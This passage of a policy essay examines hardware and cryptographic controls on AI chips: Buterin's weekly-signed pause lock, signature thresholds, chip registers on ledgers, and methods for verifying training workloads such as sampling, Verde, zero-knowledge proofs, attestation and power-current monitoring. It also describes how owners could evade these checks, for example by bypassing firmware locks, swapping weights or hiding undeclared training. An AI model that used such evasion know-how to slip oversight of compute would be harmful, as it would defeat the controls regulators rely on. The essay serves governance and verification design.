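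Because committee members are chosen at random, an attacker who controlled half of all validators would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting 342 seats on a given committee. The greater danger is that members collude or accept bribes once they know they have been chosen. Succinct, a company that builds light clients, replies in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Sync Committee* that the signatures on a false header would identify the culprits. It adds that large, well-known operators such as Lido and Coinbase hold more than 40 per cent of the stake and would never take part. This is more reassuring about thieves than about governments, which can give orders to well-known companies. Musnitsky, *Snowfork's Analysis of Sync Committee Security*, which comes from developers who rely on the committee to connect Ethereum to another blockchain, calls its guarantee "slightly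 weaker" than that of the full chain.

A chip may also outlast the protocol it was built to follow. *EIP-8390*, a draft from August 2026, would abolish the sync committee and the light-client system that depends on it. Routine upgrades cause a milder version of this problem. Ethereum's *Gloas Light Client* sets out new data formats for one upgrade and explains how to convert existing software. A chip whose light client could not be updated might stop recognising Ethereum and shut down, even though nobody had decided on a pause.

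Zero-knowledge proofs may be better than relying on the committee. Ethereum created the committee because a light client in 2021 could not check the votes of all validators. A powerful computer could now check them and produce a short proof for the chip to verify, which would bring the chip's guarantee much closer to that of the full chain. The component would still need updates when Ethereum changed its rules.

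### Would a log with witnesses do as well?

Publishing a message so that nobody can hide it does not require a blockchain. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which an authority sends each statement to a group of independent witnesses. The witnesses check it for obvious errors, record it in public logs and add their own signatures. A user's device can check the signatures offline, and it rejects any statement that too few witnesses have signed. In the prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and their combined signature was roughly 100 bytes.

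The witnesses for the weekly message might be 100 universities, regulators, chip makers and campaign groups in different countries, with chips requiring signatures from 67 of them. A secret authorisation would then need 67 witnesses to sign it and all of them to keep it secret. If one of them leaked it, every chip owner could use it, because the message names no chip. The drawback is that 34 witnesses could, by accident or malice, stop the chips by blocking a message that all three signers had approved.

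Such a log would probably work as well as Ethereum, and it would be easier to build into a chip. The component would need only a list of public keys and a rule for counting signatures, and no outside community could change the format. The best argument for the blockchain is that anyone with enough money can become a validator, whereas somebody has to choose the log's witnesses. But the scheme already requires governments to agree on three international bodies, and if they can do that, they can probably agree on 100 witnesses too.

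### How many signatures to require

Buterin asked for three signatures out of three, which makes it hard to keep the chips running when they should stop, but also means that one missing signature halts them even when they should run. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, because of a technical fault or a missed deadline. All three then sign in 0.99³, or 97.03 per cent, of weeks, and the chips halt in the remaining 2.97 per cent. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one accidental halt is 1 − 0.99^156, or 79 per cent.

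If two signatures out of three were enough, the chips would halt only when at least two bodies failed in the same week. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, about 0.03 per cent a week or 1.5 per cent a year.

Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, meaning that someone else controls what it signs. Under 3-of-3, captured bodies can authorise the chips during a pause only if all three have been captured, which has a 0.1 per cent chance. Under 2-of-3, the chance rises to 2.8 per cent. Captured bodies can also refuse to sign. Under 3-of-3, one refusal would halt the world's industrial AI chips, and there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one body has been captured.

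| Rule | Accidental halt in a given week | At least one accidental halt in a year | Captured bodies can authorise wrongly | Captured bodies can force a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2.97% | 79% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2.6% |

On these assumptions, requiring five signatures out of seven is better than both smaller schemes in every column. It also means at least three bodies have to agree to start a pause, whereas any one body can start one under 3-of-3. The 3-of-3 rule will therefore appeal to people who fear AI more than an unnecessary halt.

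Accidental halts would also be rarer if each message lasted for two weeks. The chips would then stop only after failures in two consecutive weeks, which would reduce the yearly risk under 3-of-3 from 79 per cent to about 4 per cent. But a deliberate pause could take up to two weeks to start.

All these figures assume that the signers are independent of one another, which is doubtful. International bodies share member states and funders, and they might well use the same signing software. A war, or pressure from one powerful state, could affect them all at once. If a shared fault prevents everyone from signing in one week out of 1,000, the yearly risk of an accidental halt rises from 1.5 to 6.5 per cent under 2-of-3, and from 0.2 to about 5 per cent under 5-of-7. If there is a 2 per cent chance that one power controls every signer, the risk of wrongful authorisation is at least 2 per cent under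 any rule, twenty times the figure for 3-of-3 in the table. Adding signers helps only if they have different funders, software and adversaries. Buterin's requirement that one body have no military ties is a small step in that direction.

### How close is the hardware?

Nobody has built the whole scheme. In his April 2026 survey of hardware controls, Ansari classed off-switches inside chips as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. He was more doubtful about control shared among several parties. He considered it an open question what should happen when one of them fails to respond, and the choice of threshold only partly answers it.

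The quickest route is a firmware update. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year, with a basic demonstration after three months. Nvidia's public description of the H100 suggests that the chip already has the main features needed, since it refuses firmware that Nvidia has not signed and can refuse outdated versions. It may not have enough tamper-resistant memory to record used licences. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits, while weekly licences would use 260 in five years at one bit each. An owner with the right equipment could also defeat a firmware lock, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be difficult.

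Petrie's 2025 design would be much harder to remove. It scatters thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. An attacker, who usually needs only one successful attack, would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add the protections standard in bank cards.

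Petrie and colleagues instead propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which put the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler processor that checks what the chip does and can enforce rules on it. Requiring a weekly signature would be one of the easier rules to enforce. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

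How strong the lock must be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that it need not be unbreakable. For companies and criminals, breaking it should cost more than complying. A state with its own chip laboratories could probably break individual locks, so in that case tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections. This standard is more realistic than an unbreakable lock, but it would still require inspections.

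The lock may add little where inspectors are already present. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight treaty proposals they compared include kill-switches, and three include offline licensing. They consider a monitored data centre controllable without such devices, because someone can cut the power to the whole building. The lock would be most useful for new chips diverted to an unknown site, which would stop working within about a week.

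### Chips already sold

A lock built into new hardware does not affect chips that people already own. Petrie suggested that governments could require the firmware update for those chips by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Chips could then report which version they were running. Owners who expected a pause would have the strongest reason to refuse the update, and hidden chips would not report at all. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button", but they combine it with chip registries and export controls because they expect no single measure to work on its own. They also acknowledge that not all the hardware measures are ready to deploy.

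Older chips without the lock would eventually matter less as the supply of chips grew. Petrie cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If this rate held for the whole industry, every new chip had the lock from a certain date, and the old chips stayed in use, the share of computing power without a lock would fall to 10 per cent after about 2.8 years and to 1 per cent after 5.5 years. Buterin's 90 per cent cut would become possible at the first point and his 99 per cent cut at the second.

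The new chips would also take years to develop and deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work in earnest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

These timescales are awkward because Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap for the five years or so before laptops catch up with today's supercomputers. Recent trends suggest that laptops will take somewhat longer. If algorithms keep reducing the computation needed by a factor of three a year, and chips double in speed every two years, the number of chips needed for a given job falls about 1,400-fold in five years. A job that needs 10,000 of today's industrial chips would then need about seven new ones, which is still more than a laptop.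 But a few dozen good consumer chips might be enough, and Buterin would deliberately leave those unlocked.

If governments waited for a clear warning before ordering the hardware, most of it could therefore arrive too late to be useful. To avoid this, they would have to install it years earlier, without knowing whether they would ever need it. Buterin thinks this would do developers little harm because the chips would run normally until a pause began, but that is true only if the signers are reliable. If each signer missed 1 per cent of the weekly signatures, his 3-of-3 rule would halt the chips by accident about three times every two years.

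## Could a shared ledger record where the world's AI chips are?

A lock like Buterin's would cover only new chips, and inspectors can visit only the chips they know about. Most plans for a control regime therefore include a register of chips, as do seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Blockchains are not among the 34 kinds of policy in their comparison, and explicit proposals to keep chip records on a blockchain are hard to find. The practical evidence comes from ledgers for nuclear material, shipping containers and shares.

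### What the register would hold

In one detailed design, an international non-profit would keep the register. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and reports it. When a chip is sold, the buyer and seller both confirm the sale within about a week. The non-profit checks who ultimately owns each company, so a banned buyer cannot hide behind a shell company. Cloud providers also report who rents their chips, because the renter decides what the chips do. Small sales to low-risk buyers, such as gamers, drop off the register but leave a receipt investigators can follow up. The rest of the register would be public by default.

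A printed serial number would be too easy to copy, so the chip would prove its identity by attestation, using its secret key. Separate security components that do this cost less than a dollar, while an AI chip costs $40,000 or more. But the key would have to be in the AI chip's own silicon, because someone could move a separate component to another chip.

The register also needs regular checks on where each chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two methods. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, or a chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres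 of Singapore and cannot be in Shanghai. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. This method needs no visit and reveals only a general area. It fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a small device near Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shanghai.

Treaty members could then ask the register how many chips a company owns, for example, or which chips missed their last check.

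### One chip from factory to scrap

Suppose chip 17 goes from the factory to Acorn, which sells it to Birch. Birch rents it to Cedar, later sells it to a dealer, then buys it back and scraps it. A shared ledger can track the chip correctly only if someone reports each step truthfully.

| Step | What the register records | How the entry could mislead | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The factory reports chip 17 and its public key | The factory makes more chips than it reports | Inspectors compare its output with the materials it bought |
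| Sale | Acorn and Birch both sign | Birch is buying for a banned company | A check on who owns and funds Birch |
| Installation | Birch gives the address of a data centre | The chip is somewhere else | A visit, a camera or a timed signal |
| Rental | Birch names Cedar as the user | Cedar lets another company use the chip | An audit of Cedar's accounts |
| Resale | Birch and the dealer both sign | The dealer has already passed the chip to an unregistered buyer | A missed location check |
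| Scrapping | Birch reports that it destroyed the chip | The chip still works in a hidden cluster | An inspector who checks the key and watches the chip go into the shredder |

This is the oracle problem. A blockchain would stop Birch from recording the sale of chip 17 twice or changing an old entry, but none of the lies in the table requires either. The false scrapping report is perhaps the most tempting, because a chip recorded as scrapped is no longer subject to location checks.

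Comparing entries in a register can expose some lies. If Acorn reports sending 1,000 chips and Birch reports receiving 990, somebody has to explain the missing ten. Nuclear inspectors call this transit matching. It works only if at least one side is honest, since two companies that cooperate can make their false entries agree.

Inspectors can also check the register by looking for a random sample of the chips it lists. If it lists 20 million chips and 10,000 of them (0.05 per cent) have gone missing, inspectors would need to look for about 6,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. This method cannot detect chips that were never registered, because the sample is drawn from the register.

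A refundable deposit might encourage honest reporting. Under the non-profit design, the manufacturer might deposit 5 per cent of the chip's price, and the register would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned at $400 a year. If an instalment went unclaimed, investigators would know which chip to look for. But a smuggler whose customer paid $5,000 above the normal price could lose the whole deposit and still make a profit.

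Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip with today's technology, and could halt production if tracking failed. Older chips are harder to track. Epoch AI could not link roughly 4.5 million of them to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Governments with access to sales records could probably identify more of the owners. If every new chip were registered, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, but any they missed could stay hidden for as long as the chips worked.

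### Does the register need a blockchain?

*Do you need a Blockchain?*, by the computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, offers a short test. By this test, an ordinary database is enough unless several parties need to write to a shared record, they lack a third party that is always online and that they all trust, and they distrust one another. If all three conditions hold, the paper recommends a permissioned ledger when the writers are known and a public chain when they are not. Who may read a permissioned ledger depends on whether outsiders need to check the record.

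If every state trusted one agency, the test would rule out a blockchain. The agency could keep a signed database and give each owner a signed receipt for every entry. If it later changed an entry, the owner could show the receipt as proof of the original entry.

A permissioned ledger best suits a few rival states that all write to the register, know who the others are, and may not trust any agency to keep it. But if the only members were the United States and China, as on the first Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, every entry would need both votes. They could get the same result by each keeping a copy of an ordinary database and signing the other's copy once a day. Voting becomes useful with more members, because under a two-thirds rule no single state can then block an entry.

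Under the test, a public chain suits a ledger that anyone can write to. A chip register is a poor fit because inspectors could not use an anonymous claim of ownership to find a chip's owner. Outsiders might still want to read the register and check that nobody had altered it, which they could do without write access.

A transparency log would give them this ability. It is a public record that its operator can only add to and that outsiders can audit. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the Merkle root, represents the whole register. Changing any entry changes the root. Twenty million entries take 25 rounds of pairing, so an owner needs only 25 hashes, or about 800 bytes, to prove that its chip is in the register without showing anyone the other entries.

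A dishonest operator could still show Washington one version of the ledger and Beijing another, but they would discover this as soon as they compared roots. If the operator also had to post each day's root on a public chain, everyone would see the same one. The cost of posting a daily root doesn't depend on how many chips it covers.

| Design | Tampering | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database | The operator can change or omit entries, though receipts expose some changes | The operator sees everything and decides who else may | Lowest |
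| Transparency log | The operator can refuse entries but cannot secretly rewrite them if members compare roots | The operator sees everything, while outsiders may see only hashes | Low, but somebody must do the checking |
| Permissioned ledger | Under a two-thirds rule, at least a third of the members must cheat to approve conflicting versions | Members can see one another's entries unless the software separates them | High, since every member runs and secures a copy |
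| Public chain | Hardest to alter, because no member controls it | Everyone can see the entries, or the pattern of encrypted ones | A fee for each entry, or very little for a daily root |

A log with its root on a public chain seems the best choice if the members can agree on an operator they trust to stay online, accept valid entries and keep the details confidential. If they cannot, a permissioned ledger would be worth its extra cost.

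Secrecy is difficult in all four designs. Hashing a serial number does not hide it, because a computer can hash 20 million possible serial numbers in seconds and find the match. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. Even then, thousands of new entries from one country in a single night would suggest a large delivery. An enemy could also use a full list of locations to target missiles. The non-profit design favours publication anyway, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors.

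*The trust machine* (Burford, 2020), a King's College London study of blockchains in nuclear disarmament, suggests a compromise in which states would encrypt their declarations and post the hashes at the start, then reveal the contents in stages as diplomacy progressed. For chips, this would let a state keep its locations secret at first without being able to change its declaration later. The state could still leave some chips out of the original declaration.

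### Trials in nuclear accounting

The closest thing to a working chip register is SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for nuclear material. Finland's nuclear regulator, the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, built it. They demonstrated it in Helsinki in March 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020).

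A chip register would need much the same rules as SLAFKA, a permissioned ledger for an imaginary country with three companies that hold nuclear material and three regulators. When one company ships a batch to another, the ledger marks it as in transit, and the recipient cannot alter the record before accepting the batch. Any later change to the record cancels the mark showing that a regulator has verified it. Companies can see only their own material. The international regulator can see all of it, but with less detail about location than the national regulator.

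Finland is building a store for spent nuclear fuel more than 400 metres underground, which it expects to fill over about a century. Nobody can inspect the fuel again once it is in place, so the records become the main evidence of what is there. A chip in a data centre is easier to check because inspectors can go back and look at it.

The SLAFKA prototype handled the accounts, kept to the confidentiality rules and produced reports in the required form. It also showed regulators each change immediately, whereas inspectors now wait 30 to 60 days. But a shared database could do all of this. The developers let the computer proposing an entry approve it alone, which left out the feature that distinguishes a blockchain. They also used invented data and did not try to make the system secure. The prototype therefore provides little evidence about how well a ledger would work if a member cheated.

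*The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of an earlier Australian prototype on an imagined transfer of nuclear fuel between two countries. Burford recounts that the prototype easily met the IAEA's reporting standards. It could also account for shipments in transit, which Australia's existing system could not. Its developers warned that members of a global version might learn secrets from the pattern of transactions, even if they could not read the entries. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a third prototype and concluded in 2019 that it might help inspectors detect diverted material sooner.

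Burford's study is conceptual and includes no trial. He thinks blockchains suit disarmament well, because states that distrust one another could share a record that none of them could secretly change. He accepts that a blockchain would not replace inspections or make declarations accurate and complete, but says it would be wrong to judge it by a job it was not designed to do. That is fair, but the hardest part of a chip register is making it complete, so a blockchain can only play a supporting role. He also points out that a ledger moves trust from an agency to software. States would have to negotiate who writes, checks and repairs the code.

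### Why two commercial ledgers closed

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, chose a distributed ledger in December 2017 to replace CHESS, the system that settles its share trades, according to EY's *Special Report on CHESS Program External Review*. After repeated delays, ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to examine the new software. Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) made 45 recommendations. The day the review came out, ASX (2022) announced that it would reassess the whole project and write off A$245–255 million. It also dropped the blockchain-based design, as iTnews' *ASX halts its blockchain-based core replacement* reported.

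The failure was largely technical. The underlying problems Accenture identified were processing delays, many operations happening at once, large batches of work and other technical constraints, according to PostTrade 360°. Management made matters worse, because teams worked separately and had different ideas of how far the project had got, according to FST. The project failed even though regulators had required ASX a year earlier to appoint an independent expert to assess its checks on the project, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*.

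A chip register would put much less strain on the software. If factories made 10 million chips a year and each chip needed three entries that year, the register would receive about one entry a second, and few would be urgent. The management problems might well be worse, because the teams would belong to rival governments.

TradeLens had working software but not enough business. Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping lines, and IBM launched it in 2018 to track containers and their paperwork across the industry. By mid-2019, five of the six largest lines, which carried more than half of the world's container volume, were using it, according to ABI Research. Two of Maersk's competitors, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, took part, according to a press release from IBM (2021).

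Yet in November 2022 the two companies decided to close TradeLens. Maersk (2022) said that they had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved the full cooperation of the global industry, so TradeLens could not support itself financially. Maersk had an interest in blaming the industry rather than its own product, but its explanation is plausible because such a service is worth much more when everybody uses it. Half of the market was apparently not enough. A chip register has a similar weakness, since the owners of the chips most worth finding may choose not to take part.

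### Buterin's verdict on shared ledgers

In May 2026, cryptocurrency news sites reported that Buterin had called consortium blockchains, which are permissioned ledgers run by groups of companies, a failure. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Consortium Blockchains a Failure and Backs Cryptographic Server Upgrades* (2026) traces the remark to a talk at Arbitrum Day on 20 July 2024, and ZippFeed also places it in a video from that month. Buterin had been more hopeful in *On Public and Private Blockchains* (2015), where he wrote that ledgers with restricted access could still keep some of the guarantees of a public chain.

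Coinpedia's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Says Five Banks on One Chain Is Not a Blockchain Solution* reports Buterin's 2024 complaint that such ledgers are neither open nor private, because a company's data goes onto a network where the only readers are "you and all your closest competitors". Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin on building safer DeFi experiences, progress in East Asia* describes another reason he gave at an earlier conference. Five companies would happily form a group, but the sixth to the twentieth would stay away because the first five already seemed to dominate it. Members also had to pay most of the costs of running a blockchain. TradeLens only partly fits this account, because several of Maersk's largest rivals did join.

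States might have a stronger reason to join a chip register than companies had to join TradeLens. If manufacturers sold only to registered owners, a country that stayed out would get no new chips. But Buterin's point about competitors applies more strongly to states, because revealing military plans is a more serious risk than the loss of customers that shipping lines faced.

His alternative is to keep ordinary servers and add what he calls a "sidecar", which posts Merkle roots and proofs of correct operation on a public chain. Each state could then keep its own chip database, publish a daily root, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the day's changes followed the rules. The proof might show that every chip had exactly one owner, that none had disappeared without a scrapping entry, and that the total was below the state's agreed limit. It would reveal no locations. Such bookkeeping is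 far simpler than AI training, so the proofs should be practical to compute. But they would cover only the chips in the database, so a state could leave a chip out and still produce a valid proof.

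## Can a network check what a chip is computing?

A register can show that Birch has 10,000 chips in a known building, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. So far, governments have relied on companies to tell them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the United States had a similar reporting rule, which it revoked in 2025. Ansari found that neither included an independent way to check the companies' figures.

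In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) stresses that he is no expert but thinks the technical tools for checking what a chip is computing are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could run again during the pause.

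Suppose Birch gives inspectors what it says is a full list of the work its chips did last week. Birch might have described a training run as customer service, or left it out. Cryptography can expose a false entry but not a missing one, because a proof that Birch did the declared work correctly is just as valid if the chips also did other work.

### Running a sample of the work again

The simplest check is to repeat some of the work. Birch's computers record the program, inputs and outputs of every job, and Birch commits to these records by giving the inspectors hashes of them. The inspectors pick records at random, run those jobs again and compare the results.

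Birch will not want to hand over its models or its customers' questions. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to check the chips' work without giving these to the inspectors. Taps on the data cables provide evidence of what the chips did. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another account of the design, explains that Birch keeps the data and the inspectors receive only signed hashes of it. When the inspectors challenge a record, Birch has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where each side has a computer that it trusts. Both computers repeat the job, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The facility then cross-checks the results and releases a report in an agreed format.

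Sampling keeps the cost down. Say ten of Birch's 10,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent, are doing something other than what Birch declares, and the inspectors repeat one-minute pieces of a single chip's work. They need about 4,600 pieces for a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one false record. One chip could repeat 4,600 minutes of work in 3.2 days, so four chips could make this check every day. (In practice it would cost more, because loading a large model can take longer than the minute of work.)

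A rare but important lie is much harder to catch this way. A training run consists of many steps, each slightly adjusting the model's weights. Suppose Birch secretly trains a better model elsewhere and swaps in its weights at one step of a declared run of a million steps. Inspectors who repeat 300 random steps have a 0.03 per cent chance of picking that one. An earlier method called Proof-of-Learning instead checks the steps where the weights changed most, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found practical ways to fool it.

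### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde, a verification method from Gensyn, can find a single false step in a computation if at least one honest party has done all of it. Gensyn is building a network that pays strangers to train AI. A customer gives the same job to two of these strangers and accepts the result if their answers match. If the answers differ, a judge with very little computing power can work out who is wrong.

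Suppose Acorn and Birch each carry out the same 8,000-step training run but end up with different models. Each saved its model's state every 400 steps, 20 times in all.

1. Both send the judge hashes of their saved states. The judge finds the first pair that differs, say the seventh, so the two runs must have diverged in the 400 steps before it.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and save the state every 20. The new hashes narrow the dispute to 20 steps. They repeat these too, saving every state, and the dispute comes down to one step.
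3. A step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Both companies list the operations with hashes of what went in and what came out, and the judge finds the first one where the lists differ.
4. If they disagree about which operation belongs there or what went into it, the judge can settle it from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the result, the judge performs that one operation.

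Acorn and Birch repeat only 420 steps, about 5 per cent of the run. The judge needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), the saved states fill a few hundred gigabytes.

All this requires honest parties to get identical results down to the last digit, and normally they don't. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and because computers round after every addition, the order can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

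Gensyn therefore wrote software that fixes the order, which slows the computation. On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer, and fine-tuning one with 8 billion took 126 per cent longer. Because two parties each do the work, the total computing time is about 3.3 and 4.5 times the usual amount. Alternatively, one party can record how it rounded so that the other can round the same way. Arun and colleagues report that this slows the training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by only 20 to 40 per cent, but adds 18 megabytes of data at every step.

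Gensyn's software also works only with 32-bit numbers and one chip per party. Leading companies train on thousands of chips at once, mostly with shorter numbers.

Verde suits a marketplace better than a treaty because the second party needs the model, the data and enough chips to repeat the whole run. Under a treaty, a rival would have to train the model that the regime wants to restrict. The method would be more useful inside Cankaya's secure facility. If the two computers there produced different results for a sampled job, a judge could trace the difference to one operation and repeat it on a machine simple enough for both sides to inspect.

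### Proving the work without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, Birch needs neither a second party nor a secure facility, but producing the proof is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took over a minute to prove one pass through a model with 125 million parameters, according to Arun and colleagues. Kaizen, a system from the same year that proves training, took about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

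Training is harder to prove than inference (running a finished model). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives three reasons: training takes far more computation, often involves random choices, and carries its state from step to step.

Proofs of inference have become much faster. A 2025 preprint reported 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens a second on a single H100, as Razzaq (2026) reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The provider commits to a model in advance and then proves that this model produced each response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help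 check whether companies obey rules on the pace of AI development.

By a rough calculation, FlashProve is still far from being able to prove a leading model's training. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 3.4 × 10^10 operations, so FlashProve can prove about 4 × 10^12 operations a second. The same chip would do about 4 × 10^14 a second in ordinary AI work. Proving a computation therefore takes roughly a hundred times as long as running it. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues had put the ratio at 10,000 or more.

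A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If proving it took a hundred times as much computation, the proof would need 14.5 million H100s for the same period, or nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. Even this is optimistic, because FlashProve covers only inference, while training also has to work backwards through the model and update its weights. A run at the 10^24-operation limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need about 290 H100s for 100 days, and its proof about 29,000. A large company could afford that many chips, but the expense would be absurd for such a small model.

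Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score instead. The company commits to its model, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the company proves the score. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. The researchers tested the main operations but not the complete proof. Proving those operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

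This works well for a company that wants to show that its model is good. Under a limit on dangerous abilities, a company would want a low score, and it could get one by committing to a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could demand further proofs, like FlashProve's, that the tested model had produced every answer the company sold, but they would still miss a stronger model that the company kept for itself.

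### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation adds far less computation, because the chip does its work normally and adds only encryption and a signature. On an H100 this typically slows a language model by less than 10 per cent. If the regime approved a program that could run finished models but not train new ones, each chip's signed report would show inspectors whether that chip had loaded the program, without revealing the model or the customers' questions.

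But researchers have broken the attestation of several current products when they had physical access to the machine, and a data centre's owner always has that access. Attestation is therefore reasonable evidence about a company that has a lot to lose if inspectors catch it cheating, but weak evidence about a determined state.

### What publication on a blockchain adds

| Check | What the parties could publish | What publication would add |
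|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample | Hashes of the work records, then a random number that selects some of them | Outsiders can see that nobody changed the records or steered the choice |
| Refereed dispute | Each side's hashes and the judge's decision | A smart contract could act as judge |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hash of the model, then the proof | Anyone can check the proof, and that the company fixed its model before seeing the test |
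| Attestation | The signed reports | Anyone can see which registered chips have stopped reporting |

Most of these benefits come from publishing the information rather than from the blockchain's voting. In Cankaya's design, the inspectors already hold the signed hashes, so they would notice a changed record without a blockchain. Two governments can also choose a fair random number without one. Each sends the other the hash of a secret number, and once both have revealed their numbers, they add them. A public record becomes more useful when many countries want to follow the checks, but a transparency log would probably be enough.

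The automatic judge is the most distinctive use for a blockchain, since rival states would not have to agree on a human judge. Arun and colleagues suggest using a smart contract for this but have not built one. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the kind of fractional numbers that AI programs use. The judge may also need the inputs to the disputed operation, which can run to dozens of megabytes, and everyone could read them on a public chain. A company that wanted to keep its weights secret would probably prefer to have the judge run on a machine in a locked room.

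### Looking for work that nobody declared

Inspectors have no record to repeat or proof to check for a hidden job, but they can look for it by accounting for every chip's time. Birch's 10,000 chips have 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared jobs account for 230,000, the chips were either idle for the other 10,000 or doing work that Birch did not declare. On H100s, 10,000 chip-hours a day would be enough to reach 10^24 operations in ten weeks.

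The sum is right only if the inspectors' register lists every chip. Birch could also hide work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. To catch this, inspectors would have to time the jobs they repeated.

Another approach is to watch what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashing everything that passes. If Birch brought in training data or sent out a finished model, an auditor could later demand the data behind those hashes. Birch might still escape notice if it trained a model on data already inside and used the model only there.

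Training also uses electricity, but it may not show up on a meter for the whole building. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. In a 100-megawatt data centre, that would be 0.15 per cent of the supply. A meter also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Finer measurements work better. Software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in that research were cooperative, and Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguised their work. Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, but the counters are for debugging, and a dishonest owner might tamper with them through the firmware.

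In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored a chip from outside with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures the current. The coil recorded 23.4 hours of the chip standing idle, running finished models (inference) and training new ones. Kimpson trained software to recognise permitted work, which meant idling and inference, and to raise an alarm at anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, even when he disguised them in five ways. When he slipped training in between permitted jobs, it caught all 188 episodes, half of them within about three seconds.

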